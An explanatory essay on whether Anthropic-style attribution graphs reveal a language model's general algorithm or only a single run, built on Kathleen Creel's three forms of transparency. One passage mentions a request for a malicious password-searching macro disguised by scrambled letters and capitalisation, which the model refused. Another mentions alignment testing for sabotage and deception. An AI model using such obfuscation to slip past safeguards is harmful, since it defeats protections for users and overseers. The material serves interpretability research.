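# What a per-prompt attribution graph shows: one run of a language model or the algorithm it uses

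## Three ways to know a computational system

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) presents its graphs as descriptions of the model's computation "on prompts of interest". *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them slightly more cautiously, as graphs that "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took towards a particular output. Both descriptions concern single prompts, but people who build or study language models usually also want to know whether tracing a model's answer to one prompt shows how it answers prompts of that kind.

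A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It is a neural network, which is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. The text it is given is called the prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a longer answer, the software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

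The weights are the numbers set during training, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the intermediate values the model computes from a particular prompt, so they change from prompt to prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The plural of mouse is" and the model puts most of its probability on "mice". Someone who recorded every activation would have all the intermediate values that led to that word, but it is much less clear that they would know how the model forms plurals.

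### Creel's three forms of transparency

Philosophers of science met a version of this problem in other kinds of software. The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, wrote about climate simulations, cosmology packages and the neural networks that physicists were considering for sorting particle collisions. Some of her colleagues had become pessimistic about such systems. Paul Humphreys had argued that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg thought that the transparency they cared about was impossible to get for some complex climate models. Creel's answer was that each of these accounts had picked out one kind of knowledge, and that there are three. (She leaves aside secrecy and lack of training. Her subject is the system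 that stays opaque to skilled people with full access to it.)

Functional transparency is "knowledge of the algorithmic functioning of the whole", that is, of the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Creel illustrates its absence with patched climate models. Modellers join sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, sea ice, vegetation and other systems, and each addition forces adjustments. Many are kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical basis. The model may appear to have a tidy algorithm, but the kludges may change what the algorithm actually is, so the tidy description can be wrong even where competent people wrote all of the code.

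Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in different languages and from different components, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing how a given program carries it out. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same mathematical model with two standard software packages, CLASS, written in C, and CAMB, written in Fortran. When they compared the results, they found coding errors, and they had to do further rounds of checks on details such as the accuracy of numerical integration before the packages agreed closely enough. The scientists knew what they wanted to compute, but until then the cosmology community had not known about the integration errors.

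Run transparency is knowledge of a single execution of a program "as it was actually run", including the particular machine and input data. Creel's example is balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Powerful cosmic rays hit the telescopes' electronics and flip bits, changing a stored zero to a one or the reverse. An engineer could not find such a fault by studying the algorithm or the code, because it occurred in the hardware during a particular flight.

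Creel also includes in this category the risk scores that courts use in bond and sentencing decisions. If police arrest people of different races at different rates for the same offences, a score that counts prior arrests reflects that disparity. Detecting this requires knowing how people collected the data, how the data are distributed and how the software uses them, because the algorithm and code alone would not reveal it.

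Creel holds that a person can have any one of the three forms without the others. Humphreys had thought that if scientists could break a model into steps, each acceptable by itself and in combination with the rest, they would also have an explicit algorithm. Creel replies that one can always, in principle, trace a program's execution step by step, but the trace of a large program may not help the reader understand what the steps accomplish together. Lenhard and Winsberg wanted to attribute a model's successes and failures to its sub-models. Creel responds with a classic 1978 model by Ray Fair, in which a strong economy predicts that the party in power will win re-election. The correlation is fairly robust, and the prediction's success can be attributed to one factor, but political scientists did not accept it as a satisfying theory without an account of the process behind it.

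In calling the forms dissociable, Creel claims only that they have no necessary connection, and she grants that work on one will sometimes improve another. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, a Stanford honours thesis that applies her scheme to AI, suspects that knowledge of one form often does help with another, since a model's source code may well yield an acceptable description of its algorithm. He thinks the opposite inference is less likely, because an algorithm leaves out the hardware and the input. Creel can accept all of this. Her position rules out inferring that we know the algorithm just because we have a complete record of the run, but that record could still be evidence about the algorithm, and perhaps good evidence.

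Creel adds that although fully reducing opacity takes all three forms, one can be enough for a particular goal. Her examples are LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction, and DeepDream, which generates pictures of what an image classifier responds to. In her view, each tool improves one form and leaves the others about the same. Her dissertation, *Opening the Black Box* (2021), also assigns each way of knowing an opaque system its own explanatory purpose. Similarly, a user who wants to know why a language model gave one strange reply may need only facts about that run, while a developer who wants to predict the model's behavior on untried inputs needs some grasp of its rules.

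### The learned algorithm and its code

In machine learning, as Creel points out in a note, "algorithm" can mean either the algorithm that guides the learning or the algorithm, model or decision procedure that the system learns. A language model's learning algorithm roughly consists of showing the network a stretch of text, comparing its prediction with the token that came next, shifting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. People wrote that procedure and can read it, but nobody wrote the learned algorithm, which is whatever procedure the finished weights carry out on a prompt. Creel lets functional transparency cover both and invites others to subdivide it. Attribution graphs concern only the learned algorithm, since researchers draw them from a trained model.

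Structural transparency needs a similar adjustment. In an ordinary program the code is the text that programmers wrote. A language model has such text too, but it is short and mostly consists of instructions to multiply these numbers by those, add the results up and pass them on. Run the same text with other weights and the result is a model that behaves differently. It therefore makes sense to say that the weights, together with the fixed layout of the computation, play the part of code. Creel's own discussion comes close to this. With the input and the weights, she writes, one could trace all of the neurons' responses, and in this sense one can know, at least for smaller networks, how the algorithm is instantiated in code. (A neuron, in this setting, is one of the network's small computing units.)

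In a tiny network, reading the weights is enough to give the algorithm as well. The perceptron, an ancestor of today's networks that Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and returns 1 if the sum is above a threshold. Give it two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and set both weights to 1:

output = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > t, and 0 otherwise

With the threshold t at 1.5, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the perceptron computes logical AND. Lowering t to 0.5 makes it compute OR. There are only four possible inputs, so anyone can check them all and know the whole rule.

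Creel thinks that this breaks down in deep networks, which have many layers and thousands of neurons or more. A patient observer could still follow a new image through the layers, neuron by neuron, and predict the label at the end. He would not know why the network classified the image correctly, how much each neuron contributed, or why another network sorts images differently. So, she concludes, we know how the learning algorithm works without knowing how the learned "algorithm" brings about its result. (The quotation marks round the word are hers.)

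Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, cites Creel for the point that a path from input to output can be too complex to understand and may not capture how the parts of the model relate. Greif does not discuss Creel's scheme in his argument in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, but he also allows that every computational element of a model might be transparent while the model as a whole is not. He compares the elements to letters of an alphabet, because individual letters have no meaning and someone who had only the letters could infer very little about the language.

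Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for the mechanisms inside neural networks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) report that neurons and individual weights often fail to map cleanly onto meaningful roles, which is why the field has moved to more abstract or distributed units. They also describe a common motivation for the work, which is that many different algorithms can solve the same task, so a model's success does not show which one it uses. For example, one model might store the plural of every noun separately, while another stores only the irregular plurals and adds "-s" to everything else. Both would give "mice" as the plural of "mouse", and they might even go through much the same internal steps on that prompt, because both retrieve a stored form. The difference would only show up on a regular noun like "table".

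Creel qualifies this conclusion, however, by saying that the observer who traces the neurons is in the dark "without further analysis". Attribution graphs attempt such analysis. *Circuit Tracing* explains that the method replaces parts of the original network with a more interpretable component and traces the steps through it. An argument about bare neurons does not automatically apply to graphs whose units researchers chose because people can understand them. But better units do not by themselves show that the steps on one prompt amount to a general rule.

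### Runs of an AI model

Creel's paper predates attribution graphs by five years, so applying her categories to them goes beyond what she wrote. Kearns later applied run transparency to AI, where he takes it to mean having logs of individual training or inference runs (an inference run is a use of the finished model), including the input data, the hardware used and the results. He adds that even partial access, such as a digital copy of the input data, gives some run transparency. Such a log may contain no activations, but Creel's definition refers to the program as it actually ran, which seems broad enough to include these intermediate values.

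Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, start from the questions that people ask of a system, such as a rejected job candidate asking why the employer turned her down. For each question, they consider whether the modelled structure of the decision process is enough to answer it or whether the answer requires information about a particular implementation or trace. They say their scheme overlaps only partly with Creel's, and what they call "structural" is often closer to her functional transparency than to her knowledge of code. They also set aside whether the person asking could understand the answer, whereas understanding is central for Creel. This difference matters for a language model because a file with every activation from one run might contain the information needed to answer a question without giving any human reader insight.

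### Single-case claims and general claims

Creel's terms describe what a person knows about a system. For judging particular findings, it is easier to classify the claims researchers make. A single-case claim is about how the model produced one output on one prompt, such as the claim that it completed "The plural of mouse is" with "mice" by retrieving a stored form. A general claim is about how the model handles a stated class of prompts, such as the claim that it retrieves a stored form when asked for the plural of an irregular English noun.

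A general claim has to name the class it covers, because a wider class needs more evidence. "Irregular English nouns" is narrower than "English nouns", which is narrower than "requests for plurals in any language", and evidence that is enough for the narrowest class might be far from enough for the widest. Even a true claim about the widest class would describe only a small part of what a language model does, so it would fall far short of functional transparency in Creel's full sense, which is knowledge of the whole.

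Published descriptions of attribution graphs do not always make clear whether a claim is about one prompt or a whole class of prompts. A write-up on Neuronpedia, a website where readers can explore such graphs, says they represent the interactions on a particular prompt and offer "circuit hypotheses", which researchers can validate and refine with intervention experiments. (A circuit is a set of connected parts that together do some job in the network, and an intervention is a deliberate change to the activity of one of them.) A circuit hypothesis could be of either kind. Suppose a researcher suppresses the parts that seem to retrieve the stored form, and "mice" disappears from the output. This result supports her claim about that prompt much more than her general claim, because the model might produce "geese" by another route.

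## What an attribution graph records about one prompt

The first worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the acronym of a fictional organisation. The Anthropic researchers gave a small 18-layer research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The model's vocabulary has a single token for "DAG", so one graph can cover the whole answer. Because the organisation is fictional, the model presumably assembled the letters from the words in the prompt rather than retrieving a stored acronym.

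Some of the material in an attribution graph is the same for every prompt, and some comes from this prompt alone. Whether the graph can support a general claim depends a good deal on which parts are shared.

### Features

Language models like this one are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token of the prompt. Each layer in turn adds to these numbers. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of neurons, then transform the information at each token separately.

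Individual neurons often lack a clear role. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using different units, called features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that is active on a limited and often interpretable set of inputs.

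Each feature belongs to one layer and has two sets of weights. Its encoder weights determine which patterns in the residual stream make it active:

activation = encoder weights · residual stream, if this exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise

A feature's decoder weights determine what it contributes to the output of the MLP at its own layer and at every later layer (hence "cross-layer"). Training pushes the transcoder to match the real outputs of the MLPs while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic also studied, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%.

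People label the features by reading passages that activate them and looking at the output tokens they promote. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, and others, which the researchers label "say DAG" or "say D_", promote particular outputs. The researchers warn that their interpretations of features are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active.

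After training, the encoder and decoder weights are the same for every prompt. The same 10 million features are available for an acronym and for a question about basketball. The prompt affects only which features activate, where, and how strongly.

### The replacement model and its local version

A transcoder that imitates the MLPs well enough can replace them. The resulting model, called the replacement model, keeps the original attention heads and runs on any prompt, so nothing in it is specific to the acronym.

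To test how closely the replacement model follows the original, the researchers compared the two models' most likely next tokens. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two agreed in about 50% of cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude "boring" ones. Agreement might well be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The models disagree partly because errors accumulate. Each layer of the replacement model receives slightly wrong inputs from earlier layers, and the researchers trained the transcoder only on the original model's activations.

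A model that often gives a different answer is a poor guide to why the original gave this one. So for each prompt the researchers build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention patterns, which are the proportions in which each head draws on the earlier tokens;
- the normalisation denominators, by which the model rescales the residual stream as it goes along;
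- the errors, meaning the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's version of it.

The local replacement model holds the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values and adds the errors back in as constants. Its activations and outputs therefore match the original model's exactly on this prompt.

The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a worse transcoder would also match once its larger errors were added back. The researchers compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. All three recorded quantities are specific to this prompt, so if someone changed "Digital" to "Federal", the researchers would have to run the original model again and record new ones.

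### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the features that are active at each token, the errors, and the candidate output tokens. An edge from a source node s to a target node t represents the direct effect of one on the other in the local replacement model. When the source is a feature, its size is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold. Suppose that a feature has two sources, one with activation 4 and weight 0.5 and the other with activation 2 and weight −0.25. The edges are 2 and −0.5, so the total input is 1.5. If the feature's threshold is 1, it is active.

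This sum is exact because freezing attention and normalisation makes all the connections between features linear. Every part of a feature's input therefore has a source in the graph, though the source is sometimes an error node.

The formula seems to divide neatly into a part that depends on the prompt, a, and a general part, w. *Circuit Insights* (2025) presents a transcoder attribution in just this way, as an "input-dependent" activation multiplied by an "input-invariant" weight, which is the product of the source's decoder weights and the target's encoder weights. That is right for effects that travel straight up the residual stream at one token. (*Circuit Tracing* also studies such prompt-independent connections separately, under the name of global weights.) But an effect that passes from one token to another has to go through attention heads, and then w depends on the prompt as well.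 For an effect that goes through a single head, it is

w(s→t) = attention from t's token to s's token × (decoder weights · what the head copies · encoder weights)

The part in brackets is the same for all prompts, but the first factor is one of the frozen values. When several heads or chains of heads carry an effect, the graph sums them into one edge. In the acronym example, the model has to move information from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the end of the prompt. The edges that best explain the answer therefore include attention values from this run, and a reader cannot tell from their size how strong the same connections would be on another prompt.

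The finished graph shows three main paths. Features for each of the three words promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" for "Digital" and "say _A" for "Analytics". These feed into "say DAG" and the output token, some through an intermediate group, "say DA_". Features that are active inside an acronym also contribute to the output. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which their method does not explain.

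### Pruning and grouping

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies the method with transcoders to open models, computes edges for only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly because larger graphs do not fit well in memory. Nobody could read a graph of that size, so the next step is to prune it.

Pruning needs a measure of how much each node matters to the output. The researchers take the absolute size of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Calling the resulting table of edges A, they compute

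B = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A covers one-step paths, A² covers two-step paths, and so on. Their sum, B, gives the total influence of one node on another along every path. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The thresholds were chosen by hand, and the paper describes them as arbitrary.

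To show what is lost, the researchers use a second invented acronym, in which the model completes "The International Advanced Security Group (IA" with "SG". They measure completeness, the share of the nodes' input that comes from tokens and features still in the graph, with more weight on influential nodes. The rest comes from errors and from whatever they pruned. The default setting leaves 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, so about 30% of the weighted input comes from sources that a reader of the graph cannot examine. A looser setting keeps 236 nodes and raises completeness to 0.87, while the strictest one they show keeps 27 nodes and lowers it to 0.58.

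The replacement score is stricter than completeness. The research groups writing on Neuronpedia compute it as the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", has a completeness of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61. With transcoders that each write to a single layer, completeness is almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score falls to 0.37.

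Even 55 nodes are a lot to take in, so the researchers also combine features into supernodes. In the acronym example, "digital" matters only because it starts with a D, and its three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers draw them as one box. In a sentence about digital cameras, the first letter would be irrelevant, and there might be good reason to keep the three features separate. The features are the same for all prompts, but the researchers group them by judging their role in a particular prompt.

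The researchers tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. They call the process "inherently somewhat subjective". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) offers a clustering technique that reduces the work people must do to make and label supernodes. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". The 0.70 in the "SG" example is therefore a score for the pruned graph, and a diagram drawn from such a graph contains less.

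### How closely the graph matches the model

The local replacement model gives the right output on its prompt, but it could get there by different steps than the original model. To check, the researchers intervene in the original model. In the acronym example, they reversed the sign of the feature activations in one supernode at a time. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, and "say DA_" fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. Reversing "say _A" had little effect on the output, and the effect became visible only when they multiplied the activations by −5. The researchers attribute this partly to "say _A" containing one feature while "say D_" contains six.

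These experiments check only a few hand-picked steps. A direct edge is also almost certain to pass, because attention stays frozen during the intervention, so the effects further down the chain are the real test. For a broader check, the researchers took 20 prompts, switched off every feature in each graph one at a time, and measured how much the activity of later features changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. So if one feature has a large influence on another in a graph, switching it off will usually change the other a lot in the model too. The correlation only compares the order of the effects, so the graph could still be wrong about their sizes or about a particular edge.

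Long chains are less reliable. In a further test, the researchers disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes at each layer. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (where 1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over more layers. The replacement model matched the direction of the changes much better than their size, and larger transcoders did worse on size. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause, since normalisation in the original model would rescale a disturbance. They also froze attention in both models for this test, so the figures exclude any disagreement that would come from the heads attending elsewhere.

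A cross-layer transcoder can also make a computation look shorter than it is. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from single-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapses these steps into features at the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read and is one of the main reasons for preferring cross-layer transcoders. But in the single-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph omits part of its computation.

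*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of failure in a toy model that computes Boolean functions and whose true circuit is known. A cross-layer transcoder can turn a multi-step computation in this model into a sum of one-step computations with the same behaviour. The toy result doesn't establish how often this happens in language models, but it does mean that a graph can give the right answer and still misdescribe the run, whether or not it generalises.

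### What the record of the run leaves out

The frozen attention patterns cause the most obvious gap. An attention head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and copies information from them. The graph includes the copying but takes the choice of tokens as given. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, so it shows that the model said "Sally" because the word occurred earlier. It does not show why the heads attended to that word rather than another. Earlier research had explained this behavior in much smaller models, where the heads attend to the word that followed the current one earlier in the text. In this prompt, "Sally" had followed "Aunt".

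The problem is worse with a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked the same model when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to the "B" in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as correct. The researchers later found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial, but the mechanism they proposed remained largely conjecture. They found that frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

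Error nodes leave a different kind of gap, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. In one example, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a malicious macro that searches for passwords, scrambling the capitalization and some of the letters in the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers could not determine what had activated the features behind the refusal. They did not find this surprising, because the prompt is unlike typical text and a transcoder probably does badly on it. This is a problem for using graphs to study attempts to get around a model's safeguards, since such attempts are often deliberately strange.

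The third omission is inactive features, which an attribution graph leaves out by default. This omission is harder to notice because it leaves no trace in the graph, but a feature can matter because it is inactive. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features that represent familiar names suppress them. When the prompt concerns Michael Jordan, the model can answer partly because the "can't answer" features are off.

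The researchers found these inactive features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. Someone who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but there are tens of millions of inactive features, too many to try in practice. So even an explanation of why the model answered this one question about Michael Jordan may depend on evidence from a second run.

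### What later work has repaired

Attention has seen the most progress. Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where heads attend. A head computes an attention score for each pair of tokens, using a query from the token that receives information and a key from the token that supplies it. If x is the residual stream at the first of these and y the residual stream at the second, then the score is

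score = xᵀ W y

where W is a matrix of fixed weights belonging to the head. The researchers write x and y as sums of features plus a remainder and multiply out. Each resulting term is the contribution of one pair of features, and they can list the pairs in order of size. They also compute "head loadings", which are the shares of an edge that each head carried.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads combine two rules of thumb, one that looks for any name and another that looks for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the keys of between 3% and 10% of the heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, they found that the heads generally favor correct answers, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice. Moving the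 "correct answer" features from option B to another option changed the model's answer.

A third case shows that a graph cannot show why two answers differ if the reason is in the attention heads and the graph adds up all the heads in a single edge. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" feed strongly into the features behind the answer, and the small differences between these inputs did not explain why the answers differed. The answers differed because the effect came through different sets of heads depending on whether the colour fitted.

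To keep track of individual heads in this extension, Kamath and colleagues built their graphs on sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features at each layer but do not imitate the MLPs' computation. As a result, the effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge a risk that these edges are uninterpretable or "highly 'local'" to the prompt. Their graphs cover more of the run than the original graphs do, but some of their edges may be less informative about other prompts.

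The method also explains each attention score separately, although how much a head attends to one token depends on the scores of the others too. Finding out why a head didn't attend more to the other candidate tokens still takes manual work. In an attempt to trace where the "correct answer" features came from, error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

The errors have been hard to reduce. The groups writing on Neuronpedia tried training transcoders for GPT-2, a small older model, so that the replacement model's outputs would come closer to the original's. The gap between the two models' predictions shrank from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so matching the outputs more closely had not made more of the computation traceable.

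*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) instead tries a single limit on active features shared by all layers, so each token can use more features in the layers where they are needed. At the same total of 360 features per token, this was slightly better than a fixed limit for each layer, raising the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 on average over 100 prompts.

Access has improved much more. In May 2025 Anthropic released the method as an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, which lets anyone with a suitable open model compute a graph, view it and intervene on its features. The Neuronpedia write-up lists support for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of one to four billion parameters, a separate library from the research group EleutherAI, and more than 7,000 graphs made by visitors to the site. The write-up had not yet reproduced the attention extension on open models, and it found that in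 many cases error nodes were "simply too prevalent" to trace the important circuits. *CLT-Forge* (2026) later added a library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing graphs at larger scale.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text. Like the original method, it holds attention and normalisation at their values on the given prompt and relies on human experts to work out the final circuit from the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, another newer application, also freezes attention and normalisation.

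Developers have also begun to use the graphs on large commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company experimented with attribution graphs, alongside other interpretability methods, to investigate specific behaviours of the model. This was part of its alignment assessment, which tests for behaviour such as sabotage or deception.

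## The case that a graph gives knowledge of one run only

Many researchers who work on attribution graphs agree that a graph covers a single run. The groups writing on Neuronpedia call the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. They explain that a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers x and y. *Circuit Tracing* concedes that circuit research ultimately aims for globally valid connections, while its own graphs are valid only locally.

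Creel's work on software suggests a stronger argument than these remarks, which could be read as applying only to current tools. On this argument, even a flawless graph, with no error nodes and a full account of attention, would leave the model's algorithm unknown.

### Following one path through a program

Humphreys thought a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. Creel replies that the obstacle is size, not speed. Anyone can read the log of a run after it has finished, but checking some programs line by line would take longer than a human lifetime. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed a stricter standard that avoids this problem. It requires that a person be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction, using the input and the model's parameters, in a reasonable time. Pruning an attribution graph has a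 similar purpose, because it cuts millions of edges down to a number that someone can follow.

Creel objects to both proposals because following one input to one output does not make the whole program transparent. A program can have a few simple paths while the rest is too complicated to understand, so under either proposal its transparency would depend on "the luck of the simplest path". She asks whether a model would count as transparent if the only path anyone could trace led immediately to an error message. She grants that knowing a path has some value, but denies that the transparency of one prediction can substitute for the transparency of the model.

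This kind of luck affects attribution graphs too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The case studies they published are successes, which they describe as a biased sample shaped by the limits of their tools. The runs that people can read may therefore differ systematically from the runs they can't, and studying the readable graphs more closely would not reveal the difference.

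Humphreys and Lipton could respond by requiring a person to be able to trace every path. Creel thinks this would still be the wrong requirement. There are infinitely many possible inputs, and nobody could know they had traced every path without already knowing how the code fits together. (Language models limit the length of their input, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens.) Adding up traces also gives only a collection of instances, not a general rule. To predict how a program will treat a new input, a person has to know how its components relate to each other, not just which routes earlier inputs took.

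*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a thought experiment to show how uninformative such a collection could be. Suppose someone makes up a separate component for every input in a dataset. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own input and plays no part on any other. The collection would match the model on every input in the dataset, but it would only be a lookup table. It would reveal nothing about how the model computed its outputs, and it would be useless for a new input.

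Attribution graphs are not entirely arbitrary, because they all use the same set of features, which the researchers trained on the model's real activity. But a local replacement model matches the original model on its own prompt by construction. A thousand graphs would therefore all match their prompts perfectly, whether or not the features captured anything general.

### The branch not taken

A very small program is enough to show the gap between a trace and an algorithm:

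if n is even, return n / 2; otherwise, return 3n + 1

On the input 4, the program finds that 4 is even, divides it by 2 and returns 2. This trace doesn't show what the program does with odd numbers. A program that returned 0 for every odd number would produce the same trace, and so would one that crashed on them.

How much the reader can infer also depends on what the trace records. If it includes the test for evenness, she at least knows there is another branch. If it includes only the numbers 4 and 2, she can't tell that the program halves its input, because subtracting 2 from 4 or taking the square root of 4 also gives 2.

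An attribution graph records much more than two numbers, but it is limited in a similar way because it normally includes only active features. In *Circuit Tracing*, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" contains "lookup table features" that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Other pairs of digits use other lookup table features, which are inactive on this prompt. If the model had learned a wrong answer for 7 plus 8, the graph for 36 + 59 could look exactly the same.

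The default graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits the suppressed "can't answer" features, so it gives a reader no reason to suspect that the model treats unknown names differently.

### Two rules with the same graph

A graph can include a feature, every input to it and its exact activity, and still not show which rule the feature follows. So the problem is not limited to the parts missing from the graph, though a defender of graphs might reply that a graph does give the rule for the parts that were active.

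A feature can work much like the perceptron described earlier, which computed AND or OR depending on its threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with a weight of 1, and passes on their sum if the sum is above the threshold, and otherwise gives 0. The table compares a threshold of 1.5 with one of 0.5:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Incoming edges | Sum | Activity, threshold 1.5 | Activity, threshold 0.5 |
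|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the input (1, 1), the two features have the same edges and the same activity, so their attribution graphs are identical. But the feature with a threshold of 1.5 computes AND, while the one with a threshold of 0.5 computes OR. The graph for (1, 1) shows that the threshold is below 2, which is true of both. Telling them apart requires a second run, on an input such as (1, 0).

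Anyone who has the transcoder can also answer the question without another run by looking up the threshold. But the answer would then come from the replacement model's fixed parameters, not from the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for Texas and features for saying a capital both promote features for saying "Austin". The arrows alone do not show whether the model needs both groups or whether one strong group would be enough.

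The researchers therefore intervened in the model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features, which feed into the "Texas" ones, made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made it give completions that were not capitals. So both groups matter to the answer. But the researchers inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activity, and in the toy example this would not distinguish AND from OR. Changing the input from (1, 1) to (1, −1) brings the sum to 0, below both thresholds, so both features switch off. Setting the second input to 0 instead would distinguish them. An intervention can therefore confirm that a connection is real without showing how the model combines its inputs.

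### Influence without the function

Bushnaq and colleagues make a related argument about whole graphs. They think a full explanation of a network's behaviour would be an algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's own. It should be possible to write this algorithm as a computational graph, in which each node comes with the function that turns its inputs into its output. A person could then calculate the result from the graph and an input.

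Nobody can compute a model's output from an attribution graph alone, because the graph records how strongly one node influenced another but not the functional relationship between them. Bushnaq and colleagues say this about their own attribution graphs, which they drew for a language model with 67 million parameters after splitting its weights into components. They conclude that their explanations of the model's behaviour are incomplete, though they still consider the graphs a useful basic picture of how information flows.

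They also warn that their measure of influence can get the size of an effect wrong. They use gradients, which measure how much a node would respond to a very small change in an earlier one. An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token hardly responds to small changes, so the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the earlier node might redirect the head.

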